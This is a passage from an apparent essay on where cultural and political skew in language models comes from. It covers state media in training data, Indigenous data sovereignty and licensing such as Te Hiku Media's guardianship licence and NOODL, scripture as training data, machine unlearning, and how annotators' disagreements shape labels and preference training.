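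They suggest that the model encodes two national styles that mostly don't appear in its writing. A simpler explanation is that the prompt stated the nationality and the model could refer back to it at every word, so the probe may have detected the instruction rather than a style of writing. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information. Neither method can show which stage of training produced the results, since both examine finished models.

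### News that governments write

For state media, researchers have traced text from the training corpus to the model's answers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb collections for pages from government-owned or government-backed news outlets. Such outlets supplied 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of Turkmen and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian, but only 0.2 per cent of Chinese.

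Some of this is ordinary public broadcasting. Māori and Scottish Gaelic also have shares above 6 per cent, all from editorially independent outlets. But in Uyghur, outlets under state control account for more than half of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all the text. A model answering in Uyghur could describe Uyghurs partly in a government's words rather than their own.

Among English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The last jump seems to have happened because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. Controlled and independent state media together still made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages.

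Counting web addresses misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared 189 million Chinese pages from an open corpus with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.64 per cent of the pages shared long passages with these articles. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the figure ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages, or 0.2 per cent of all the pages, were on known government or news sites. Li and colleagues also got 0.2 per cent by counting addresses in a different corpus.

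Commercial models were probably trained on this material too. Given the first ten words of a typical 20-word phrase, they completed it between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the time.

To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same events, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. All versions then received the same kind of post-training in English. In almost 80 per cent of comparisons, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model did. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on the most scripted news answered no, while the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes.

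Ordinary Chinese pages also made answers more favourable, though less so, which means part of the effect doesn't depend on scripting. The order of training may have exaggerated the rest. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that data has more influence when it comes later in training. The scripted news came at the end of pretraining, and the same articles might have less effect if they were spread through a large corpus.

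For a commercial chatbot, the researchers could only compare answers. Nine research assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same political question, one prompted in Chinese and the other in English. Both answers were shown in the same language. The assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China, and about 50 per cent of the time on other questions. With a model as judge, the Chinese-prompted answer was rated more favourable more often for the larger models, at 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The researchers report replicating the result with the newest models available at publication.

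*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes how Chinese regulators require companies to restrict sensitive content, but those rules can't explain this result because the models are American. People writing in Chinese may simply think better of China than people writing in English do, and English is not a neutral baseline. Waight and colleagues therefore compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language. That fits their explanation, although countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone.

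### The missing experiments

Showing that one training step causes a cultural skew would require changing that step while holding the others constant, training several models with and without the change, and comparing how they portray people. The state media experiment comes close to this for one political subject, and the 25 data recipes do for English stereotypes, though with only one model per recipe. Similar experiments on filters, tokenisers, translated text and preference data would need to test things like honorifics, story plots and advice.

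It is hard to tell where in training the skew arises, because training many large models from scratch is very expensive and companies seldom disclose their data. Comparing finished models from different countries doesn't show this either. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes, a developer's region affects the training data, the supported languages and the moderation rules all at once.

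When developers don't know what causes a skew, they tend to patch the output. Biderman and colleagues give the example of the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model's association between CEOs and white men.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to get. A researcher could take a few hundred Indian office emails, cut each one off just before "kindly", and record the probability that the published versions of OLMo from each stage of training assign to that word and to "please". The researcher could then look for a cause in the stage where "kindly" first became improbable.

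## Who should decide what goes into the training data?

If models drop "kindly" because their training text contains too few Indian office emails, a developer could collect more to fix this, but people wrote those emails to colleagues, and a software company has no obvious right to them. The conflict is sharper for peoples with a long history of outsiders taking things from them. If a developer leaves their texts out, the model will describe them in outsiders' words or not at all, but taking the texts without asking treats these peoples as if their permission doesn't matter.

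*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) supports covering more languages but warns that collecting the data could repeat colonial practices. In November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig compared today's AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed land where other peoples already lived. According to *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), she thinks Māori data should remain in Māori hands.

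### Authority over a people's data

In law, data sovereignty usually means that a country's laws govern the information stored there. Indigenous writers use the term for a people's authority over how data made by them or about them are collected, used and shared. In 2018 Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, published principles that Wintec's *Data sovereignty* reproduces. They require free, prior and informed consent for collecting or using any data from or about Māori, and stronger oversight where consent is less clearly defined. Under the principles, Māori also decide which data are *tapu* (here, restricted) and which are *noa* (open).

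Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues set out an international equivalent, the CARE principles, in 2020:

- Collective benefit: the people that the data come from should gain from their use.
- Authority to control: that people decides who may use the data, and how.
- Responsibility: whoever uses the data has to show how this helps the people, and support their ability to work with data themselves.
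- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody foresaw.

The name is a reply to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset could meet all four principles even if it consisted of stolen prayers.

Privacy law mostly gives rights to individuals. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, points out that these rights offer limited protection when companies can infer things about whole groups, since no member can prevent that by withholding their own data. Some information belongs to several people at once. A woman who publishes her family tree also publishes her cousins', and Māori widely consider genealogy sacred. One person quoted in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* calls information about a family or tribe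 "inherently collective".

The argument for collective control works well for genealogies and ceremonies, and it seems strongest where members hold something in trust for one another. It is weaker for a novel or a blog post, whose author can reasonably claim to speak alone. Few people would defend letting a group veto anything its members publish.

Smart and colleagues make twelve recommendations for collecting language data, and several concern consent and extraction. Communities should decide whether they need a language model at all. Some may have more use for affordable internet access, or for fonts and keyboards that handle their script. Developers should respect a refusal, support existing local projects and examine imbalances of power before they collect anything. The collection should benefit the community culturally and economically. Researchers should also clarify who owns the data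 and who makes decisions, because an open-source dataset doesn't necessarily belong to the community. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't specify how many people have to agree, or who could refuse on behalf of a language with millions of speakers.

### Choosing and filtering the sources

Most developers start from a web crawl, which they can do without consulting anyone. BigScience, a year-long international project that produced the open model BLOOM, started by working with speakers of the languages. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pai and colleagues, 2022) describes events with local groups such as VietAI and Masakhane, an African network of language researchers, where participants listed newspapers, books and websites they thought worth including. Speakers also tested filters on text in their own language and chose the settings, so that rules designed for English would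 be less likely to discard good pages. The resulting corpus drew on about 250 sources in 46 languages.

Having speakers choose the sources took a great deal of work, and BigScience could cover only languages with enough speakers who had time to help. Even in those languages, the corpus favoured the privileged varieties that have the most digitised text. Choosing a source also doesn't give anyone permission to use it. A Vietnamese speaker who recommends a newspaper can't consent for its journalists or the people they interviewed.

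*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) discusses consent for images of people. Informed consent requires that people have enough information, understand it and agree freely. A Creative Commons licence doesn't show any of this, because the copyright holder can license a photograph without the agreement of the person in it. Recorded speech seems similar. A radio station may own its interview with an elder, but the elder agreed to speak to listeners, not to have the recording used to train a model.

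A project can ask a few hundred speakers for consent, but not everyone who wrote a trillion words of web text. Projects of that size usually let people opt out instead. Andrews and colleagues argue that this option means little for one dataset of face images, because the people in it may not know they are there.

A project can keep its promises to credit speakers, pay them or remove their voices only if someone wrote down who was speaking on each tape. BigScience documented each source, and some African projects use a "split sheet" that lists every contributor with their role and percentage share.

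BigScience also planned for a host organisation in each region to store the data after training, judge whether each new request fitted what the providers had intended, and honour legitimate requests for removal. Jernite and colleagues reject the assumption that researchers have to publish their data for their work to be inclusive or reproducible, since this requirement shuts out communities who want to take part without giving up control. But in June 2022 the organisation that would run this system was still being set up. Their account is therefore good evidence that speakers can choose the sources for a large model, but only a proposal for how regional hosts might look after the data.

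### Scripture as training data

For languages with little text online, developers often use scripture. The Bible exists in more than 2,000 languages, and its numbered verses make it easy to match a sentence with its translation. In *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) searched the main archive of NLP papers and found between 1,920 and 3,890 results for "bible" and between 291 and 547 for "quran" (the search engine's counts varied). Auditors of an early version of MADLAD-400, a large web corpus, found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages.

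Researchers usually describe the Bible as a convenient dataset and seldom mention that it is sacred. Many of the translations into Indigenous languages come from missionaries who wanted to replace the local religion. The Kenyan legal scholar Mutua describes the effect of proselytising Christianity and Islam on such cultures as cultural genocide. Hutchinson accepts this description in some cases but finds it too strong for others, because many peoples have adapted the new religion to their own ways. Some also use Bible translations to keep their language alive, so a developer who removed all scripture as a foreign imposition would be overruling them.

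Believers may also object to the use of their scriptures as data. Many Muslims regard translating the Quran as a problem in itself, yet none of the papers in Hutchinson's sample that tested machine translation on its verses discussed the ethics. A mistranslated verse could offend people in a way that a mistranslated weather report would not. Hutchinson asks researchers to discuss such risks in their papers, state their own relation to the religion, and talk to its members. He doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits for languages that have little other text to train on.

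Respecting people's authority over their own texts can hurt others. JW300 is a dataset of about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages, taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Masakhane used it to train translation models for African languages until lawyers advised in 2023 that this breached copyright. Masakhane then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused, which left speakers of African languages with less training data.

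### Guardianship in New Zealand

The best-known case of a people managing its own data is Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It has about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, recorded over more than 30 years. Transcribing the recordings by hand was slow, so in 2018 it obtained funding to teach computers the language. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes a campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and provided over 300 hours of labelled speech. The resulting program transcribes Māori with 92 per cent accuracy, and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82 per cent, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

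Te Hiku Media holds the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. As it explains in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), it considers itself the caretaker of the recordings, not their owner. Māori custom governs their use, and any benefit goes back to the source of the data. Te Hiku Media doesn't release the data openly, but it considers requests for access.

Outsiders can use some of the tools if they sign a binding agreement. Kukutai reports that the agreement forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, and building collections of Māori text or speech. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit recordings for transcription remain the guardians of those recordings. Many commercial services take broader rights over what their users upload.

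A later agreement shows how this works with an archive. In December 2023 RNZ, the public broadcaster, agreed in principle to give Te Hiku Media access to old radio programmes. Ngā Taonga, the archive that looks after them, then held an online meeting and spoke directly with individuals and tribes. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions that the three organisations settled on:

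- Nobody makes money from access to the recordings.
- The archive supplies only material that has already gone out on air and carries no restrictions.
- Nobody rebroadcasts or reuses it except as agreed.
- The partners review whether the tools have improved at handling dialects and at transcribing names no longer in use.

The approach has spread within New Zealand. One government lab uses the guardianship licence by default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a group representing tribal leaders published a framework for protecting Māori data in AI and urged government agencies to adopt it. In 2026 Keegan, a university researcher, chose not to release a synthetic Māori voice publicly and was discussing its guardianship with three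 tribes.

Te Hiku Media has useful tools and the trust of the people who recorded their voices, a better outcome than most data projects achieve. But it has unusual advantages. Māori make up about 17 per cent of New Zealand's population, a founding treaty upholds their authority over their treasures, and the government is funding Te Hiku Media's main language project for seven years from 2020. A people of 3,000 in a hostile state couldn't expect the same result from copying the licence.

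The licence is also legally limited because it can bind only those who sign it, and a company can copy a broadcast from the web without signing. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. She thinks the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

### Different terms for richer users

Standard open licences offer everyone the same terms. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) argues that this is unfair when users have very unequal resources. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company can download the same recordings, but only the company can turn them into a product within weeks. The paper's alternative is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL.

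*NOODL*, Tarkowski's (2026) analysis for the Mozilla Foundation, explains the licence's terms. All users must credit the source and share adapted versions under the same licence. Users in Africa and other developing countries (any country the World Bank doesn't classify as high-income) have no other obligations. Users elsewhere must also provide a benefit that the dataset's provider specifies in advance, such as money, computing power, training or a role in building the system. The licence allows commercial use.

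The first dataset under the NOODL licence contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Its makers held workshops where contributors designed the rules for sharing the dataset and chose the licence. Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam*, the dataset's information page, also states that each speaker gave informed consent. Combining group decisions with individual consent is better than relying on either alone. It gives the participants authority over the recordings they made, but not over Dholuo itself, which anyone may speak or write without permission.

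The licence divides users by whether they are in a high-income country, which has awkward results. China isn't on the World Bank's high-income list, so a large Chinese AI company owes no benefit, while a Kenyan student in London does. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world, as its own Esethu licence does. That presumably covers the Chinese company, but it also groups a university in Bolivia with one in California.

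Tarkowski finds the rules on benefits underdeveloped and asks what a community could do if a company ignored them. Few datasets use the licence. In April 2026 he described it as applying to only one, but at least two others use it. Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) offers some 350 clips of English-language radio from northern Uganda, and Mozilla Data Collective's *Mvele_ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* pairs speech and text in Mvele with French. Both collections are small, and it is too early to know whether the licence will do much to benefit the people who made them.

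### Can a community take its data back?

Consent normally includes the freedom to withdraw it. Andrews and colleagues suggest an online system where people choose which uses to allow, or a board of participants that decides for everyone. Either could remove files from a dataset, but this wouldn't change a model that has already trained on them.

Training adjusts the same parameters in response to every document, so a developer can't find the ones that contain a particular community's songs and erase them. Work on this problem goes by the name of machine unlearning. Let A(D) be the model that results from training on dataset D, and let R be the texts to remove. An unlearning method U should give

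U(A(D), R) ≈ A(D without R)

The altered model should behave like one that never saw R. The only sure way to do this is to retrain without R, which costs about as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the text. It is hard to prove that they worked, because a model may refuse a request for a song but complete the song when given its opening line. If the developer has published the parameters, other people will also have copies of the original model that nobody can take back.

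A developer could prepare for withdrawals by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers by vote. Removing one document would then mean retraining only one model, a twentieth of the work. But if a community withdraws 100 documents scattered at random among the parts, the developer would probably have to retrain all 20 models, because the chance that any given part contains none of those documents is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Keeping the community's documents together in one part avoids this, but then only one model in 20 is trained on the community's language, and the others can outvote it.

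The number of people who withdraw also matters. One speaker could withdraw their recordings from Te Hiku Media's collection without much effect on the transcription program, but if all the speakers did, fully removing the influence of their recordings would leave the program unable to transcribe Māori.

Developers probably can't keep a promise to remove a people's words from an existing model on request. But they can promise to delete the files that contain those words, leave them out of future models and set a date for retiring the current one. They can also keep sensitive texts out of training and store them in a database that the model searches when it answers, where a deletion takes effect at once.

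### Recordings that only some may hear

Suppose a university holds 40 hours of ceremonial songs that an anthropologist recorded in the 1960s. By custom, only initiated members of the singers' community may hear them. The singers have died and never signed anything. A developer asks the university for a copy to train a model because little other recorded speech exists in their language.

Even if the university owns the tapes, it has no good claim to decide who hears the songs. Under the Te Mana Raraunga principles, the community would decide whether the recordings are restricted. The RNZ agreement suggests that a sensible start is to use only unrestricted material that people have already heard on the radio. The university can also attach the community's conditions to the recordings. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have done this by labeling wax cylinder recordings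 from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, as Kukutai notes, but they guide institutions that want to behave well.

Archive staff can check who is asking before they play a tape, but a model has the same parameters for every user. It can't reliably restrict a song to initiated members, and anyone who can use the model may be able to extract part of what it learned. The danger also depends on what the model does. A transcription program mainly turns the user's own audio into text, whereas a synthetic voice could sing in the style of a dead singer for anyone who asked. The community might reasonably refuse the developer's request and still run a transcription program on its own computers, for initiated members only.

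Transcripts of the songs may already be on the web. A developer could filter them out, but the community would normally have to hand over the words it wants to protect. It could instead supply hashes, which are short codes computed from each passage. The developer would compute codes for its own text in the same way and discard any passage whose code matches, without receiving the songs from the community. A different spelling produces a different code, so this would catch exact copies but miss many others.

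Disagreement within a community is a harder problem. A council of elders might refuse all use of the community's songs, while younger members in a distant city, who can't attend the ceremonies, want to learn them from an app. The council may be protecting the songs or its own position. Te Hiku Media acknowledges that communities who withhold knowledge from outsiders sometimes keep it from their own people, and 84 per cent of the members of its five tribes live outside the region. Smart and colleagues tell researchers to investigate local power relations, but an outside developer is badly placed to settle an argument about who deserves to hear a sacred song.

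The developer has a strong reason to wait while members argue, because a community that refuses today can agree next year, but nobody can reliably undo the training. Waiting is risky, though, if the last people who can explain the songs are in their eighties, since they may die before the community decides. Meanwhile, the younger members can record their own everyday speech, and the council has no comparable claim to stop them. Each contributor would then have a veto over the use of their own voice, and the community would have one over what it holds jointly. This rule would prevent the younger members from releasing the songs over the council's objection. That seems right for a ceremony, but it would be wrong to give the council the same veto over a newspaper.

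### What restrictions cost

Open data has public value because anyone can check it for errors or build something its makers never imagined, without needing to know the right person. Guardianship requires staff to handle requests for access. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* explains that Te Hiku Media is a small team, can't answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities. A good project from an unknown applicant could easily fail to get access.

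*Kaitiaki* (Jones, Mahelona and colleagues, 2025) argues that open data is harmful when developers build language tools for Indigenous peoples, and that accounts of its benefits usually leave those peoples out. Omino, one of the lawyers behind NOODL, makes a milder criticism, saying that the communities she consulted do want to share but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". For example, a large company can combine an open dataset with its own data and take over the market before local developers have found the computing power to compete.

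Withholding text doesn't keep a language out of models. Developers can still use scripture, machine translations and whatever a crawler finds, so a community that withholds its best writing may get a model that handles its language badly and describes the community even worse. Te Hiku Media avoided the worst of this by building good tools itself. A community that can't afford to do that is probably better off sharing everyday text on fair terms and keeping back ceremonies and genealogies. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of similar languages under open and restricted licences, but nobody seems to have made one.

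### Would more data save a language?

Developers sometimes justify collecting data from small languages by saying it will help preserve them. Bird (2026), in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, argues that languages disappear because their speakers face persecution, displacement and genocide, which are political problems that language technology doesn't solve. Bird adds three reasons to doubt that multilingual models are useful everywhere. Most people in the world are multilingual and already use a few dozen widely shared languages to find information and take part in the economy. Ninety per cent of languages outside the most widely spoken have no standardised writing. And there will never be enough data to build robust models for these languages.

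The claim about data is a forecast that better methods might prove wrong. The point about multilingual speakers is stronger, but it concerns access to information, and people also want a language for other reasons, such as understanding a recording of their grandmother. Bird's paper is a broad attack on the AI industry. It relies on other people's research and offers no new evidence on language loss.

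Even so, the history of the Māori language supports his main point. The language declined because the government suppressed it for decades, and efforts to revive it began in the 1970s, long before anyone trained a model on it. Campaigners marched, petitioned, went to court and set up radio stations. Te Hiku Media's transcription program is useful because those stations had recorded native speakers and because people today want to hear them. Bird allows for technology in this supporting role.

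To keep its language alive, a community may need schools, land or official recognition much more than a chatbot, so refusing to share its recordings does not mean choosing to let the language die. A developer who cites the language's survival as a reason to override that refusal is promising a result that data can't produce.

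## Whose judgement should count when data are labelled?

Even when a community agrees to share its texts, somebody still has to judge them. Developers pay annotators to label posts or chatbot replies as offensive or harmless, and use the labels to train filters and test models. Annotators also rank answers for preference training and write example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Training then pushes the model towards the annotators' opinions of what is rude, kind or sensible.

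### One text and a hundred annotators

Suppose 100 annotators read a short text about a minority people. Eight of them belong to that people, and all eight find the text demeaning. Twelve of the other 92 agree, making 20 in total. A developer training a filter has to turn these answers into a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (demeaning).

| Rule | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80 against 20 | 0 |
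| Full distribution | 20/100 | 0.20 |
| Half the weight to members, half to everyone else | (8/8 + 12/92)/2 | 0.57 |

A majority vote discards the 20 objections and labels the text harmless, just as it would a text nobody objected to. After enough similar examples, the model learns that descriptions of this kind are harmless.

If the developer keeps the full distribution, training typically minimises

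L = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

where q is the share of annotators who objected and p is the model's prediction. The loss is lowest when p = q, so the model learns that about a fifth of annotators would object. The developer still has to choose a threshold. A filter that removes anything above 0.5 would let this text through, and one set at 0.1 would remove it. The figure of 0.20 also hides who objected, because 20 objections scattered at random would produce the same number. Separate figures for members (1.00) and everyone else (0.13) would preserve that information.

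If members get half the total weight, each member's vote counts 11.5 times as much as a non-member's. The target rises to 0.57, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would now remove the text.

Each rule for combining annotators' labels depends on a value judgement. Taking a majority vote means treating all annotators as equally good judges and accepting that a small group will lose whenever it disagrees with everyone else. Using the full distribution of labels means treating disagreement as information, but a group still has influence only in proportion to its numbers. Giving extra weight to members of the group concerned assumes either that they understand the words better or that they have more at stake. The argument from stakes is close to Darwall's view that someone whose foot is being stood on has a special authority to complain.

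Having a stake doesn't make someone a better judge of facts, though. If Turkish annotators' votes had carried extra weight, Orhan Pamuk's statement about the killing of Armenians might have been labelled demeaning. Extra weight is easier to defend for labels about how a text portrays people than for labels that determine which facts may appear in a model's output.

Preference training can erase a minority's view even when the developer keeps every vote. Suppose the same 100 people choose between an answer with the remark and one without it, and 80 choose the first. A reward model that fits these votes will typically score that answer higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If the two answers were equally likely before training, then in theory preference training makes the odds of the first over the second 4^(1/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With β = 1,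 the remark appears 80 per cent of the time, which matches the vote. With β = 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1 and it appears 94 per cent of the time.

Real panels are also much smaller than 100. If a developer drew five people at random from this group, there would be a 65 per cent chance that none of them was a member, and only a 5 per cent chance that a majority would call the text demeaning.

### How far do countries disagree about offence?

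Three datasets from 2023 and 2024 helped establish that disagreement between annotators is more than carelessness. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A pool of 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, whereas most projects use three to five. Another 123 raters, all American, each judged the same set of 350 conversations. The dataset keeps the distribution of votes for each group of raters, so researchers can try different ways of combining them.

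*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts that 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled as hate or not hate. Five people from each country judged each post, and their majority view became that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 per cent of posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7 per cent), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0 per cent). Language models matched the Australian, British and American labels best.

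Some of this disagreement would have occurred within a single country, because two panels of five often reach different verdicts by chance. Lee and colleagues compared the countries with panels drawn at random from all the annotators. On average, agreement between two countries was 2.58 standard deviations lower than agreement between two random panels, so nationality does seem to matter. However, they recruited the Singaporeans and Americans through different companies than they used for the other three groups, which may account for part of the gap.

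One CREHate post complained that Malays in Singapore act "holier than thou". The Australian and British panels labelled it hate, but the Singaporean panel didn't. Singaporeans presumably know the context better, but Malays are a minority there, so the national label may mostly reflect what other Singaporeans think about a complaint against Malays. The national label has the same problem as the majority vote among the 100 annotators.

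The largest of the three datasets is D3CODE, by Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024). Its 4,309 participants came from 21 countries in eight regions and rated 4,554 English social media comments for offensiveness. Each comment received at least three ratings from every region. Participants also answered a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. Davani and colleagues report that ratings differed substantially between regions, and that individuals' moral values shaped these differences. They chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them, so the results don't show how often people disagree about ordinary text.

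Participants could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that Americans understood English comments less well. Perhaps people elsewhere were more reluctant to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings were guesses.

### Asking more people which answer is better

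Newer datasets collect preferences between whole answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for PRISM. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. Everyone took part in English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to simulate letting a panel choose its favourite of the 21 models for everyone else; they didn't train a model on them. Small panels were more likely to choose badly, and panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the US data, panels of 100 white people did better for the population on average than representative panels of 100, but non-white people were worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have picked the white panel. Even the most popular model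 was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when Americans compared it with up to three others.

Recruiting more varied annotators doesn't help much if they must choose between similar answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but nobody can choose the religious reply if the model never offers it. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found a wide spread of preferences in every country. In English, almost all the answers from each of the 21 models they tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values. When a model generated four answers to the same question, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained one that leaned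 traditional.

The proposed remedy is for the developer to ask one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" together, instead of sampling four separately. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 per cent. It also made training more effective when Zhang and colleagues tried to steer two Llama models towards one end of a value dimension at a time, such as traditional or secular. Models fine-tuned on the varied sets beat the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time, roughly chance, for those fine-tuned on separately sampled answers.

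GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in that experiment and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn from varied answers, but not what it would learn from people. The Community Alignment dataset, which came afterwards, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 human annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about a single question. Annotators also explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons. These explanations matter for dignity because Margalit's test for humiliation depends on people's reasons, which a vote doesn't record.

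Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) recruited no annotators for *PLURAL*. They took the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 invented dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. Training reduced the distance between the model's answers and the country's scores on a different framework of cultural values by 15.7 per cent for Japan and 27.7 per cent for India. Telling the model where the user lived reduced it by between 1.4 and 6.3 per cent. Training on Community Alignment helped moderately for India but not for Brazil.

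Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained model's reply more typical of their country's values than the original model's 66 per cent of the time, though the result for Brazil alone wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had picked the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so the effect in ordinary use would probably be smaller. GPT-5 Mini both wrote some of the training data and scored the automatic test.

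The five trained models still differed much less than the five countries did, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation between the national profiles. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept 30 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that preference training removes many of the differences present in the dataset, which fits the arithmetic of the 80 votes and the 20.

The survey respondents never saw the replies that models wrote on their behalf. If someone told an interviewer that men have more right to a job than women, models wrote several replies arguing for this. The researchers consider this faithful to the survey and leave others to decide what to do about it. But agreeing with a sentence in an interview is much weaker evidence than choosing a reply to a particular woman who has asked for career advice.

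### What should developers ask people?

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt to answer this question, a dataset called Re³Culture. The researchers recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, checked their ties to the culture, and sampled across age, gender and region or ethnicity. Participants chose realistic situations they considered culturally important. They then ranked the values at stake, wrote the reply they thought right, and listed replies to avoid. They did this once by their own standards and once by what they believed their community expects.

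The results cast doubt on several common shortcuts. Differences between demographic groups within a culture were nearly as large as those between the four cultures (0.306 against 0.354 on the same scale). A person's answers to a standard values questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values they would put first in a real situation only 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. When language models simulated members of a culture, their answers were closer to what people thought their community believed than to what people believed themselves. The models' answers also matched those of adults under 45 better than those of older adults.

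Yao and colleagues also examined why PRISM participants preferred one answer to another, using only conversations about values or controversial subjects. Agreement on values appeared as a reason in 11.4 per cent of the written feedback, and helpfulness in 55.7 per cent. People don't always name their real reasons, and may call an answer helpful because it matches their outlook. Even so, developers can't safely treat "Indians preferred answer A" as evidence of Indian values, because answer A may just have been clearer.

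Asking people to rank values directly is better, but the ranking adds less than the researchers suggest. A model classified 95.3 per cent of the written replies as fitting the participant's ranked values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, 84.5 per cent still fitted, so most replies were compatible with either order. The dataset also can't show how different these cultures are in general, because participants could use only situations they had rated as culturally distinctive.

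Participants can also say what a model should avoid. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries. When asked to name the three kinds of identity that matter most to their culture, 48 per cent included religion or tradition, more than chose any other. About two-thirds of those people considered it sensitive for AI to depict. Only 4 per cent named caste, but 65 per cent of those people considered it sensitive, so a developer who protected only the most frequently named categories would miss it.

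The survey also asked whether any aspect of the respondent's culture should never appear in AI output. The share who said yes ranged from 23 per cent in Mexico to 43 per cent in Cameroon, and their examples included prayers, sacred rituals and historical traumas. No country had a majority for yes, and in eight of the 13 countries more people said no than yes, so Van Liemt and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a significant global consensus.

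A majority vote would still settle this poorly, since the people who hold a ritual sacred may be few. But the examples need different treatment. Withholding a restricted prayer does outsiders little harm, whereas a model that never mentioned slavery, which some American respondents named, would leave out the people who suffered it. An objection is a good reason to ask who would be harmed by leaving the material out, and then to decide case by case.

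### Can a few people speak for a culture?

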